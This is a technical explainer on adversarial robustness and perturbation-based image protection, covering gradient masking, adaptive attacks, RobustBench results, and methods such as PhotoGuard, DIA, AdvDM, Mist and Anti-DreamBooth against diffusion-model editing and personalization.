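A defense can withstand PGD merely because it removes the gradient that PGD follows. This is called gradient masking. Suppose a developer rounds every color value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. The output then changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD stays at its random start and the accuracy looks high. The network is still vulnerable, because a change of 2 in the file can change the network's input by 16. For example, a value of 119 becomes 112, while a value of 121 becomes 128.

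An adaptive attack is designed with the defense in mind. Against the staircase, an attacker can apply the rounding when computing the output but ignore it when computing the slopes, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Xu's team treated their printer in much the same way. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a related network without the rounding and transfer it, or use a black-box attack that needs no slopes. One such attack is Square Attack, part of AutoAttack, which tries random changes to square regions and keeps those that help.

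AutoAttack catches many weak defenses without any adaptation. RobustBench lists three published defenses with accuracies of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.00 percent under it. But it can miss some masking, so the leaderboard also records the result of the strongest known attack:

| Defense | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack | What the stronger attack used |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD |
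| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Perturbations transferred from the network it builds on |
| MeanSparse, added to a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, added to a 2024 network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |

The last three defenses each add a component to an existing robust network. Under AutoAttack, each seemed to improve on its original network. Under the adaptive attack, each did slightly worse than the original networks, which scored 66.56, 71.07 and 73.71 percent respectively, so the apparent gains came from AutoAttack's weakness as a test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still describes the last defended network as the most robust, at 75.28 percent, because it uses only the AutoAttack column.

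One warning sign is easy to check. An attacker with full access can also run any black-box attack, so a black-box attack that does better than a gradient attack suggests that the gradients are misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing tool, screens networks for this before the main test, with a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes it, includes adaptive attacks, attacks of several kinds, and a check that each one has converged. The paper that introduced *RobustBench* invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, so that developers don't just tune their defenses to AutoAttack.

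Mądry's method has held up well under this scrutiny. RobustBench lists the method's CIFAR-10 network at 44.04 percent robust accuracy, less than two points below the 2017 figure. So the conjecture about PGD was nearly right for this network, though nobody has proved it.

### How single-step training fools itself

The network trained on FGSM images in 2017 is an example of unintended gradient masking. It correctly classified 95.1 percent of the FGSM images and 90.3 percent of the unaltered images, but none of the PGD images. The higher accuracy on FGSM images than on unaltered ones is a sign of label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and because it takes only one step, the pattern is regular enough for a network to identify the label from it.

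Training with FGSM rewards a low loss at the point FGSM reaches. The network can achieve this by becoming robust, or the loss can curve so that following the gradient from the original picture doesn't lead to a damaging change. In the two-pixel example, FGSM reached a loss of 0.1, while the maximum was 1.9. A network with that kind of loss around every training picture appears robust when tested with FGSM, but PGD defeats it by recomputing the gradient after each step.

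Researchers now call the sudden version of this failure catastrophic overfitting. It is easy to miss because accuracy on unaltered pictures stays high. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that FGSM training gave 74.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255. At 12/255, the network still classified 80.2 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, but none under attack. Small budgets are safer because the loss is closer to a straight line over a short distance. N-FGSM, which adds random noise before the step, kept 30.2 percent accuracy under attack at 12/255, but it can also fail at larger budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested it on CIFAR-100, a version of the collection with 100 classes. At 8/255, N-FGSM nearly matched ten-step PGD training, with 22.7 percent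 accuracy under attack against 23.8 percent. At 32/255, it fell to zero, while PGD training kept 4.1 percent.

Single-step training remains attractive because it takes little compute. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a strong single-step method collapsed in half of its runs. With a safeguard added, all four runs avoided collapse and reached 50.45 percent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Only multi-step PGD training did better in that comparison, and it took several times as much compute.

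### Robust classifiers today

In April 2026, the best confirmed result on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71 percent, with 93.68 percent on unaltered pictures. The network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It was still trained with PGD, using ten steps per update, so each update took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Most of the training pictures, 300 million of them, were synthetic. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels and fell into just ten classes.

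More computing power alone won't close the gap. The team trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90 percent. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

Part of the remaining error may come from the attacked pictures rather than the network. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their network got wrong. Assuming they would have recognized all the others, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set was 90.46 percent, close to the predicted limit. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labeled object or seemed to show a different one. Excluding these raises the network's accuracy to 79.49 percent.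 Three judges from the team are a weak basis for an exact number, but the pictures show that a budget of 8/255 can change what a person sees in a tiny image.

Robust models are also still less accurate on unaltered images. In Bunzel's comparison, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5 percent, while the ten most robust networks average 93.65 percent. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. For 41 robust networks, Bunzel found a published result for the same architecture without adversarial training, and the robust versions were 7.9 points less accurate on average. The gap is larger on harder tasks, about 14 points on CIFAR-100 in the same kind of comparison.

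### The informed opponent

This work gave image protection a standard optimizer, with known ways to choose the steps, the random start and the projection. It also set a standard of evidence, which is to test a defense against an attacker who responds to it. In the min-max problem, the developer fixes the weights first and the attacker responds to them. A protector also moves first, and the unauthorized user may respond by adapting the generator to protected images.

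A test that only runs the protected photograph through an unmodified generator leaves out this response. Mądry's results show how much this omission can matter. The robust network classified 86.0 percent of PGD images correctly when the team computed them on an ordinarily trained network, but 50.0 percent when they ran the same attack on the robust network itself.

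## Protecting a photograph from editing: attacks on the encoder and the sampling process

To run PGD on an image generator, a protector has to choose a quantity for the program to raise or lower, because a generated picture has no correct label from which to compute one. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that the lack of a label also makes it hard to measure whether an attack has worked.

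An edited photograph is useful to an unauthorized user if it looks real, follows the prompt and still shows the person or thing in the original. The protector needs to spoil only one of these qualities, but none of them has a formula with a gradient. The protector therefore has to optimize something the computer can measure, such as the position of the latent, and hope that this makes the edit worse.

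### Autoencoders, face editors and face recognition

Researchers studied this problem before diffusion models existed. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce an input, in this case a picture. In 2016, Pedro Tabacof, Julia Tavares and Eduardo Valle attacked autoencoders by altering the input picture until its latent was close to that of a second picture, the target. The decoder then produced something like the target. They found autoencoders harder to fool than classifiers, because a closer match to the target required a more visible change. In 2017, Jernej Kos, Ian Fischer and Dawn Song compared this kind of attack with two others, one of which used the autoencoder's training loss.

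Nataniel Ruiz, Sarah Adel Bargal and Stan Sclaroff used such attacks for protection in 2020. They worked on generative adversarial networks (GANs) that edit faces, for example by changing the hair color or the expression. For such a network G, they looked for a perturbation that moves the output as far as possible from the normal one:

choose δ to maximize ‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖²

This needs no target picture, but it rewards any difference from the normal output, including differences that don't make the edit less convincing.

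Attacks on face recognition have a clearer objective. These systems turn each face into a list of features and treat two photographs as showing the same person if their features are close. Fawkes, a 2020 poisoning tool from the University of Chicago, alters a person's photographs so that their features move toward someone else's. A recognition model trained on the altered photographs learns the wrong features for that person and should then fail to recognize a new, unaltered photograph. LowKey, from 2021, is instead meant to keep altered photographs in a company's database from matching a new photograph of the same person. It computes the perturbation using several feature extractors at once and includes blurred copies of the picture, much as EOT averages over transformations.

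Salman and colleagues cite a warning by Evani Radiya-Dixit's group about defenses of this kind. The protected photographs stay online unchanged, so anyone who wants to use them can often wait for a model that the perturbation doesn't fool.

### The encoder attack

Salman's team brought the latent attack to Stable Diffusion with software called PhotoGuard. The simpler of its two methods, the encoder attack, pulls the latent of the photograph toward the latent of a plain gray image:

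choose δ to minimize ‖E(x + δ) − z_gray‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here z_gray = E(gray image), which the program computes once at the start. A person still sees the photograph, but the generator receives a latent similar to that of a gray image, so it has little information about the photograph to use in the edit.

The team used ε = 16/255, a step size of 2/255 and 200 steps. On the 0 to 255 scale, one PGD step is

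δₖ₊₁ = Clip(δₖ − 2 · sign(gₖ), −16, 16)

where gₖ holds the slopes of the squared distance with respect to the pixels at x + δₖ. The sign is negative because the program wants to reduce the distance. It also has to keep every value of x + δ between 0 and 255. A value can cross its whole interval in 16 steps, so 200 steps leave plenty of room for changes of direction. The attack can start at δ = 0, because the photograph's latent is normally far from the gray one and the slopes there aren't zero.

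The algorithm printed in the paper differs from this. It adds each signed step to an accumulated δ, clips δ to the budget, and then subtracts all of δ from the already altered image. If the slope for one color value keeps the same sign, δ is 2, 4, 6 and 8 over the first four rounds, while the total change in the color value is 2, 6, 12 and 20. The change exceeds the budget of 16 in the fourth round because the clipping limits δ and not the total change to the image. The listing for PhotoGuard's second method has the same flaw. This is presumably a slip in the printed version, since the paper states the budget correctly and names PGD as its method. Subtracting δ from the original photograph in each round would fix it.

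### The diffusion attack

The encoder attack does not stop the generator from following the prompt. When Salman and colleagues edited the tennis photograph after this attack, the picture had visible flaws, but it still showed two men in wedding suits. Their second method, the diffusion attack, aims at the finished picture instead of the latent:

choose δ to minimize ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

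The function f is the entire editing process, which consists of the encoder, the repeated denoising steps guided by the prompt, and the decoder. The target can again be a gray image, or random noise. With this attack, the wedding suits disappeared from the edit.

The method needs a lot of computation and memory. To find the pixel slopes, backpropagation has to go back through the decoder, every denoising step and the encoder, and it normally keeps the intermediate values of every network pass in memory. The team's edits used 100 denoising steps, and the full computation did not fit on a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory. The team therefore computed the slopes through only a few steps, which meant optimizing the perturbation for a much shorter process than the one it later had to disrupt.

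The function f also depends on the prompt, which the protector can't know in advance. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* gives some evidence that an attack can still work when the prompt changes. Its experiments attacked internal layers of the denoising network using one prompt, then edited the same photograph using another. The edits matched the new prompt about as badly as edits made with the original prompt had matched that one. But both prompts were variations on captions of the same photograph and were meant to keep its main subject, whereas an unauthorized user may ask for something unrelated.

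### What PhotoGuard's test measured

For their main test, Salman and colleagues made 60 edits with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and compared the edits of protected photographs with those of the unprotected ones. Their measures included the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). FID compares the averages and spread of features that a neural network extracts from two sets of pictures, and it is 0 for identical sets. SSIM compares pictures in pairs and is 1 for identical ones.

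| Change to the photograph | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 82.57 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

Random noise is a better reference point than zero for judging the FID scores. The team treats an FID far from zero as a sign of success, but the score is also far from zero for random noise, which they say leaves the edits almost identical. FID tends to come out too high for small sets, and 60 pictures are very few. Compared with random noise, the encoder attack raises FID by 48 and the diffusion attack raises it by 85. The two attacks rank in the same order under SSIM and the other measures in the paper.

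These numbers measure how different the protected edits were, but not whether they were worse. Two edits of the same clean photograph made with different random seeds also differ, and both may be convincing. The study doesn't include this comparison, so it's unclear how much of the measured difference was harmless variation. The printed examples do look damaged. As a more direct measure for the diffusion attack, the team used CLIP, a network that places pictures and texts in a shared space, to score how well the edits fit their prompts. They fit less well after the attack.

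The choice of seeds also favored the protection. For each photograph and prompt, the team first searched for a seed that gave a realistic edit, then used that seed on the protected copy. Reusing the seed isolates the effect of the perturbation, but it compares an edit chosen for its realism with a single attempt on the protected copy. An unauthorized user could also search for a seed that works on the protected copy, and the test doesn't show how long that would take.

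### Edits that follow the prompt more closely

*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* describes a larger test with less favorable results. The researchers applied PhotoGuard to Flickr8k, a set of about 8,000 captioned photographs, and edited each picture with and without protection in Stable Diffusion v1.5, using five seeds fixed in advance. A language model rewrote the captions into two sets of prompts, one close to the original captions and one distant from them. For a photograph of a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin, the close prompt described a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house, and the distant prompt described two cats on a couch.

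The authors then scored how well each edit fitted its prompt, using CLIP-S, a measure based on CLIP, and PAC-S++, a related measure whose developers added examples made by generative models to its training data. They also asked for changes of style, such as Cubism or Baroque, and there they tested two tools for protecting artworks, Mist and Glaze, as well. The table gives the share of pictures whose protected version followed the prompt at least as well as the unprotected one:

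| Protection and task | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, close prompt | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| PhotoGuard, distant prompt | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| PhotoGuard, new style for a photograph | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Mist, new style for an artwork | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Glaze, new style for an artwork | 54.1% | 56.9% |

If protection did not affect how well edits follow the prompt, each share would be around 50 percent. Several shares are only a little higher, but none is lower, which is what a protector would want.

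According to the paper, a diffusion model edits by replacing what looks like noise with new content, and it tends to keep the rest. A perturbation makes the latent look noisier at each step, which gives the model more freedom to follow the prompt. If this explanation is right, the pattern of the perturbation shouldn't matter. In the paper's test, adding plain random noise with a standard deviation of 5 on the 0 to 255 scale also raised the average match with the prompt.

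However, following the prompt is only part of what an unauthorized user wants. A model that ignored the photograph and painted two cats on a couch from scratch would score very well on this test, but the photograph's owner would have no reason to object. The main results don't measure how much the edit still resembles the original, so some of the higher scores may come from edits that no longer reflect the photograph. Hong, Son and colleagues (2025) warn in *DIA* that CLIP scores can also stay high for severely distorted images, so they combine these scores with other measures.

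The two studies can both be right. Salman's team showed that a perturbation changes the edits, often visibly, and the later test shows that it doesn't reliably stop the model from following the prompt. The later finding fits the result of the encoder attack, which left the wedding suits in place. A convincing test would let the unauthorized user choose the seed and have people judge whether the edit looks real and still shows the same person.

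### Is the encoder the weak component?

A perturbation could disturb a latent diffusion model's encoder or its denoiser, the network that predicts the noise. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, argue that nearly all the damage happens in the encoder. They examined PhotoGuard and two methods that attack the denoising loss, and they offer three observations.

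First, the pixel changes stayed within 16/255, but the largest change in the latent was up to ten times as large when the team put pixels and latents on a common scale. This is plausible because each of the roughly 16,000 latent numbers depends on many pixels, so small changes can add up as they do in a linear score.

Next, the team decoded the latent of a protected picture without any denoising. The result had the same blur, colored patterns or traces of the target image as the finished edit, so the denoiser had neither created these flaws nor removed them.

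Finally, they bypassed the encoder and ran PGD directly on the latent to see whether the denoiser alone could be fooled. They allowed changes of 0.5, nearly ten times the pixel budget on the common scale. The denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well. This is the most direct evidence of the three, though it rests on examples rather than a measured success rate.

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* comes to the opposite conclusion. In these experiments, the attacker chose one component of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and maximized the change in its output, with ε = 0.1 and 15 steps. The scores describe how well the edits fitted their prompts and how similar they were to the edits of the clean photographs, and lower numbers mean more disruption:

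| Component under attack | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.74 | 1.000 |
| None, random noise instead | 34.18 | 0.198 |
| Encoder | 33.82 | 0.226 |
| Residual blocks of the denoiser | 29.89 | 0.076 |

The attack on the encoder did hardly better than random noise, while the attack on the denoiser's residual blocks (groups of layers that process the latent) was clearly stronger. The setup differs from PhotoGuard's in ways that could explain the weak encoder result. The encoder attack had no target image and took 15 steps instead of 200. The edits also used a fairly high strength setting, 0.7 out of 1, so the model added a lot of noise to the latent before denoising it. The ranking was less clear for inpainting, where the user keeps one region and repaints the rest, as with the tennis photograph. There, the encoder attack lowered the CLIP score slightly more than the attack on the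 residual blocks.

The two papers' results are also more compatible than their conclusions suggest. An attack on the residual blocks still changes pixels, so the perturbation passes through the encoder first. Xue's unsuccessful attack changed the latent directly, bypassing the encoder. Both results make sense if the encoder turns a small pixel change into a large latent change, and measuring the loss deeper in the model helps make that change more harmful. In that case, the best place to measure the loss may not be the most sensitive component.

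A protector may still prefer to attack the encoder because this takes less memory and time and doesn't require knowledge of the rest of the generator. *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024) reports strong disruption with minimal knowledge of the model, and calls its setting nearly black-box.

### Diffusion models without an encoder

If the encoder is what makes these models vulnerable, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels should be much harder to disrupt. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, tested this by running PGD on the denoising loss of several models of both kinds, with full access to each. They then edited the altered pictures by adding some noise and denoising them again. FID here compares the edits with a collection of ordinary pictures, so a large increase means that the edits have become less natural:

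| Model | Works on | FID, unaltered | FID at 4/255 | FID at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | latents | 45 | 113 | 226 |
| DiT | latents | 131 | 167 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | 85 | 87 | 86 |

Perturbations of up to 4/255 damaged the edits made by both latent models, while perturbations of up to 16/255 barely changed the FID of the pixel models. Xue and Chen also tried PhotoGuard's diffusion attack on pixel models, and it failed too.

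They attribute this to the denoiser's training on pictures with random noise of every strength, which means a small extra disturbance is not unusual input. A rough calculation supports this. With pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, a change of 16/255 becomes about 0.125. At a step where ᾱₜ = 0.25, the model halves this change to 0.063 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.87, about 14 times as large. If an encoder first makes the change ten times larger, 0.63 remains after halving, which is nearly as strong as the noise.

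This can't be the whole explanation, because a perturbation's effect doesn't depend on its size alone. Training on random noise barely protected Goodfellow's digit classifier from FGSM. But that noise was no larger than the perturbation, and no noise was added to the altered digit before the classifier received it. A diffusion model adds fresh noise during the edit. The protector can't predict this noise, so the same perturbation has to work for many different draws of it.

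The attacks in this comparison were also designed for latent models, and Xue and Chen changed little besides moving the loss from latents to pixels. The experiment shows that existing methods fail on pixel models, but an attack designed for those models might still work, just as many classifier defenses looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. Still, a photograph that is already online can only have been protected with existing methods. An unauthorized user with a good pixel-based generator can edit the picture directly, or use the generator to remove the protection and then edit the picture with another model.

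### Attacking the inversion

The editing methods described so far add random noise to the latent and then remove it under a new prompt. Many newer methods avoid this randomness by inversion. They run DDIM, a deterministic sampler, backward to find the noise from which the model would have generated the photograph, then run it forward from that noise with the new prompt. Because the starting noise is specific to the photograph, the edit can keep much more of the original.

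Each backward step first estimates the clean latent from the predicted noise η̂, then blends the two again at the next, noisier level:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · η̂) / √ᾱₜ

zₜ₊₁ = √ᾱₜ₊₁ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₊₁) · η̂

An exact reversal would need the noise prediction at zₜ₊₁, which isn't known yet, so the method uses the prediction at zₜ. The process is deterministic, which helps a protector because there is only one path to attack and, unlike in ordinary editing, no need to estimate an average over draws of noise.

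Hong and colleagues argue that earlier protection works poorly against inversion because its objectives don't account for this path. The encoder attack affects only the starting point, and attacks on the denoising loss use single, randomly chosen steps. Their DDIM Inversion Attack (DIA) comes in two versions. I(x) denotes the noisy latent that the inversion finds, and R the process that turns it back into a picture.

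DIA-PT: choose δ to maximize ‖I(x + δ) − E(x + δ)‖²

DIA-R: choose δ to maximize ‖R(I(x + δ)) − (x + δ)‖²

DIA-PT makes the latent change as much as possible along the path, which corrupts the noise that the edit starts from. DIA-R follows the path in both directions and pushes the reconstruction away from the photograph. Both use PGD, with ε = 0.05, 20 rounds and a path of 10 steps.

Salman's team had run out of computer memory when computing slopes through a whole path. Hong and colleagues save only the latent at each step. Then they work backward, recomputing one step at a time and multiplying its slopes into the running gradient, so the memory holds the details of only one step at a time. DIA-PT takes about 40 seconds per picture and DIA-R just under two minutes. Both use 6 to 7 gigabytes of memory.

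The team tested nine combinations of an inversion method and an editing method on the 700 pictures of PIE-Bench, a benchmark for image editing, using Stable Diffusion v1.4. These are the CLIP scores for five of the combinations, where a lower score means that the edit fits its prompt less well:

| Inversion and editing method | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | DIA-PT | DIA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, plain DDIM | 25.7 | 24.6 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
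| DDIM, MasaCtrl | 25.0 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| Negative-Prompt, Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.5 | 21.7 | 17.5 | 15.1 |
| DDIM, Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.9 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Direct Inversion, Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.8 | 26.0 | 26.1 | 26.3 |

DIA disrupted most combinations more than PhotoGuard did. In the plain DDIM case, an encoder attack called PID did better than both versions, with a score of 21.2, but it had much less effect on the other combinations.

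No method in the table lowered the score in the last two rows. According to Hong and colleagues, DDIM inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt edits so aggressively that even an unprotected photograph loses much of its content. Direct Inversion is a bigger problem for the protector. It corrects the path during the edit, and the team reports that the results resemble those for unprotected photographs. An unauthorized user whose editing method fails can switch to Direct Inversion.

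Hong and colleagues also measured how well the edits preserved the parts of the photograph they should have left unchanged. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for more similar pictures. Averaged over the nine combinations, it was 24.4 for unprotected photographs, 19.7 with PhotoGuard, 18.2 with DIA-PT and 16.3 with DIA-R. Edits to protected photographs therefore lost more of the original, which is closer to what the owner cares about than the match with the prompt.

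DIA-PT's advantage over PhotoGuard is smaller when the user takes more denoising steps. In a test on 140 pictures with plain DDIM editing, 20 steps gave a CLIP score of 25.2 without protection, 22.2 with PhotoGuard and 20.3 with DIA-PT. With 1,000 steps, the scores were 25.8, 24.4 and 24.2. Hong and colleagues suggest that with more steps, each disturbed step matters less and the model has more opportunity to repair the damage. DIA also optimizes its perturbation on a path of only ten steps, which is closer to a short edit than to a long one.

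## Protecting images from personalization: attacks on the denoising loss

Personalization makes the protected pictures part of a generator's training data, so the perturbation has to affect what the model learns. Three common methods differ in what they train. Textual inversion keeps the generator's weights fixed and learns only a new "word", a list of numbers that stands for the subject or style in later prompts. DreamBooth changes the weights of the denoiser, and sometimes those of the text encoder, until a prompt such as "a photo of sks person" produces the person in the pictures ("sks" is a rare string that serves as a name). LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. All three methods lower the denoising loss on the user's pictures, so an obvious attack is to choose a perturbation that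 raises this loss.

### From a low probability to a high loss

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, reached this attack from a different starting point. They wanted a picture that looks normal to people but that a diffusion model considers very unlikely. If p(x) is the probability the model gives to a picture x, the protector's problem is

choose δ to minimize p(x + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

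Nobody can compute p(x) in practice. A diffusion model reaches x through a chain of noisier versions, x_T down to x₁, and p(x) adds up the probabilities of all the chains that could end in x:

p(x) = ∫ p(x, x₁, …, x_T) dx₁ … dx_T

Liang and colleagues therefore sample chains at random from q, the fixed process that adds noise to a picture, and make these chains improbable on average. They replace the probability with its negative logarithm, which they maximize, and divide by the probability under q. The division doesn't affect the search, because the average logarithm of q is the same for every picture. This leaves

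L(x) = average over chains from q of −log [p(x, x₁, …, x_T) / q(x₁, …, x_T | x)]

which is the loss that developers minimize when they train a diffusion model. In its usual simplified form it is the denoising loss, so the attack, called AdvDM, becomes

choose δ to maximize the average over t and η of ‖η − η̂(zₜ, t)‖²

where zₜ is the noised latent of x + δ.

The argument has a gap, because L(x) is only an upper bound on −log p(x). A developer who lowers L to 5 ensures that −log p is at most 5, but when a protector raises L from 5 to 9, −log p may still be 4. The derivation makes the denoising loss a reasonable target, but it doesn't prove that the protected picture has become unlikely, so the case for AdvDM depends on experiments.

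### One iteration of AdvDM

An AdvDM iteration differs from a PGD iteration mainly in the function it raises:

| | PGD against a classifier | AdvDM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The original picture or a random one within the budget | The original picture |
| Drawn at random in each iteration | Nothing | A timestep t and a noise sample η |
| Function to raise | Loss on the correct label | ‖η − η̂(zₜ, t)‖² for this t and η |
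| Path of the slopes | Back through the classifier | Back through the denoiser and the encoder |
| Step | α times the sign of the slopes | α times the sign of the slopes |
| After the step | Clip to within ε of the original | Clip to within ε of the original |

The algorithm in the main text of the paper omits the clipping in the last row. It adds each signed step to the picture without limiting the total change. But the experiments use 40 steps of 1/255 with a total budget of 8/255, and without a limit, a color value whose slope kept the same sign would move by 40/255. The appendix gives a version for latent diffusion models that shortens each step so that the total change from the original picture stays within ε. PGD clips in the same way, so AdvDM is PGD with a new objective and no random start.

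The random draws introduce an error that PGD on an ordinary classifier doesn't have. Suppose the slope for one color value is 0.1 in nine draws out of ten and −2 in the tenth. The average slope is −0.11, so the value should go down. But AdvDM takes the sign after every draw, so it moves the value up nine times out of ten. It follows the most frequent sign instead of the sign of the average. A protector could average several draws before taking the sign, but each step would take several times as much computation.

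### Results with textual inversion

For their main test, Liang and colleagues took 1,000 photographs each of cats, sheep and airplanes from LSUN, a large photo collection. They divided each set into groups of five, learned one new word per group, and generated 50 pictures with each word. With a budget of 8/255, protection raised the FID of the generated airplanes from 39 to 170, meaning they resembled real airplane photographs much less.

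A smaller test on 100 airplane pictures shows the effect of the budget. Precision here is the share of generated pictures whose features fall within the range of real ones:

| Budget | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 54.0 | 0.659 |
| 2/255 | 54.5 | 0.295 |
| 4/255 | 116.8 | 0.090 |
| 8/255 | 186.1 | 0.037 |
| 16/255 | 217.1 | 0.015 |

Using more steps also raised the FID. At 8/255, 10 steps gave an FID of 123 and took 1.8 seconds per picture, 40 steps gave 186 and took 6.3 seconds, and 1,000 steps gave 212 and took 167 seconds.

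On the same airplanes, the team compared AdvDM with other objectives at the same budget. Perturbations computed with PGD on the classifier Inception v3 left the FID almost unchanged, at 57, so PGD is useful here but not when it targets a classifier. An attack on the encoder reached an FID of 175 and a precision of 0.023, compared with 186 and 0.037 for AdvDM. These differences are too small to rank the two, especially since the precision for unprotected pictures is 0.659 in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.547 in another. The team preferred AdvDM because, in the examples they examined, it distorted the airplanes themselves, while the encoder attack mostly added noise to the background.

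### Adding an encoder target

Textual inversion is the easier case for a protector, since the attacked weights stay fixed. DreamBooth changes the denoiser, and with it the loss that AdvDM raised, but it normally leaves the image encoder alone. This suggests attacking both. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combined the denoising loss with an encoder target y:

choose δ to maximize w · L_denoise(x + δ) − ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖

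The weight w balances the two parts and is 10,000 by default. Mist computes both parts in every iteration and takes 100 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 17/255. The default target is a dense pattern made from the word "MIST".

Liang and Wu tested it mainly on Van Gogh's paintings, with 50 generated pictures for each trained model or word. A higher FID means that the results resemble the paintings less:

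| Objective | Textual inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 237.6 | 274.4 |
| Encoder target only | 419.4 | 392.9 |
| Both, w = 1,000 | 454.4 | 429.4 |
| Both, w = 10,000 | 371.1 | 444.9 |
| Both, w = 100,000 | 416.3 | 357.1 |
| Denoising loss only | 465.8 | 376.2 |

Of the two simple objectives, the denoising loss does better against textual inversion and the encoder target does slightly better against DreamBooth, as expected. A combination with w = 1,000 does well against both, but the results don't change smoothly with w, and the default setting has the lowest FID of all the protected versions under textual inversion. Liang and Wu suspect that the two parts of the objective interfere with each other, but the pattern could also be due to chance, because an FID from 50 pictures is unreliable.

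The choice of target image mattered more than the choice of w. With the encoder target alone, DreamBooth's FID ranged from 326 for a plain black target to 498 for a photograph of a building. Targets with strong contrast worked best, but Liang and Wu tested only four targets, so this pattern is tentative.

### The model changes while it learns

AdvDM and Mist both compute their slopes on the original generator. The pictures that the owner worries about come from a later model, whose weights depend on the protected pictures. Write θ*(δ) for the weights that minimize the average denoising loss on those pictures. The problem that the protector would like to solve is

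choose δ to maximize harm(θ*(δ)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where "harm" measures how badly the trained model reproduces the person or style. Such a problem is called bilevel, because one optimization contains the result of another.

A model with a single weight θ shows how the initial loss can mislead. Suppose θ starts at 0, the true picture is the number 1, and the loss is (θ − 1 − δ)², where the perturbation δ can be at most 1 in size. Setting δ = 1 raises the initial loss from 1 to 4, so AdvDM would choose it, while δ = −1 lowers the loss to 0. Training then takes θ to 1 + δ, which is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. Both models miss the true picture by 1, so the two perturbations protect it equally well despite their different initial losses.

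Computing the slopes on the trained model doesn't help in this example. At θ = 1 + δ, the loss and its slope are both zero for every δ, even though δ alone determines the damage. In adversarial training, the developer and the attacker compete over the same loss, and Danskin's theorem justifies treating one side as fixed. In image protection, the user minimizes the denoising loss while the protector cares about the generated pictures, and a pixel affects those pictures only through the weights. An exact solution would require tracing that influence back through the whole training run.

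Measurements on a real generator support the same conclusion. Park and colleagues protected faces with AdvDM's objective at a budget of 12/255. Before any personalization, this raised the size of the denoiser's error from 40.5 to 57.4, which roughly doubles the squared error. They then trained a LoRA on four pictures per person and computed a face score by multiplying the share of generated pictures in which a program found a face by the average similarity of those faces to the real person. A protector wants this score to be low, but it fell only from 0.406 to 0.346.

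### Training a surrogate along with the perturbation

Anti-DreamBooth, developed by Thanh Van Le's group in 2023, simulates the unauthorized user's training while it computes the perturbation. Its main version, ASPL, alternates between training a surrogate model and attacking it. In Park and colleagues' settings, each round trains a copy of the denoiser and text encoder for three steps, then holds the weights fixed and takes six PGD steps that raise the copy's denoising loss. Fifty rounds give 150 training steps and 300 PGD steps. Each PGD step changes a color value by about 0.64 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, so 300 steps are more than enough to reach any value within the perturbation budget. A simpler version, FSGM, attacks a surrogate that is already fully trained.

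The alternation resembles adversarial training, but Anti-DreamBooth keeps the perturbation and discards the surrogate, whereas Mądry's team kept the weights and discarded the perturbations after each update. Anti-DreamBooth optimizes the perturbation against the surrogate at many stages of training, which is an improvement on AdvDM. But it holds the weights constant during each set of PGD steps, so the gradients still omit the perturbation's effect on later weights.

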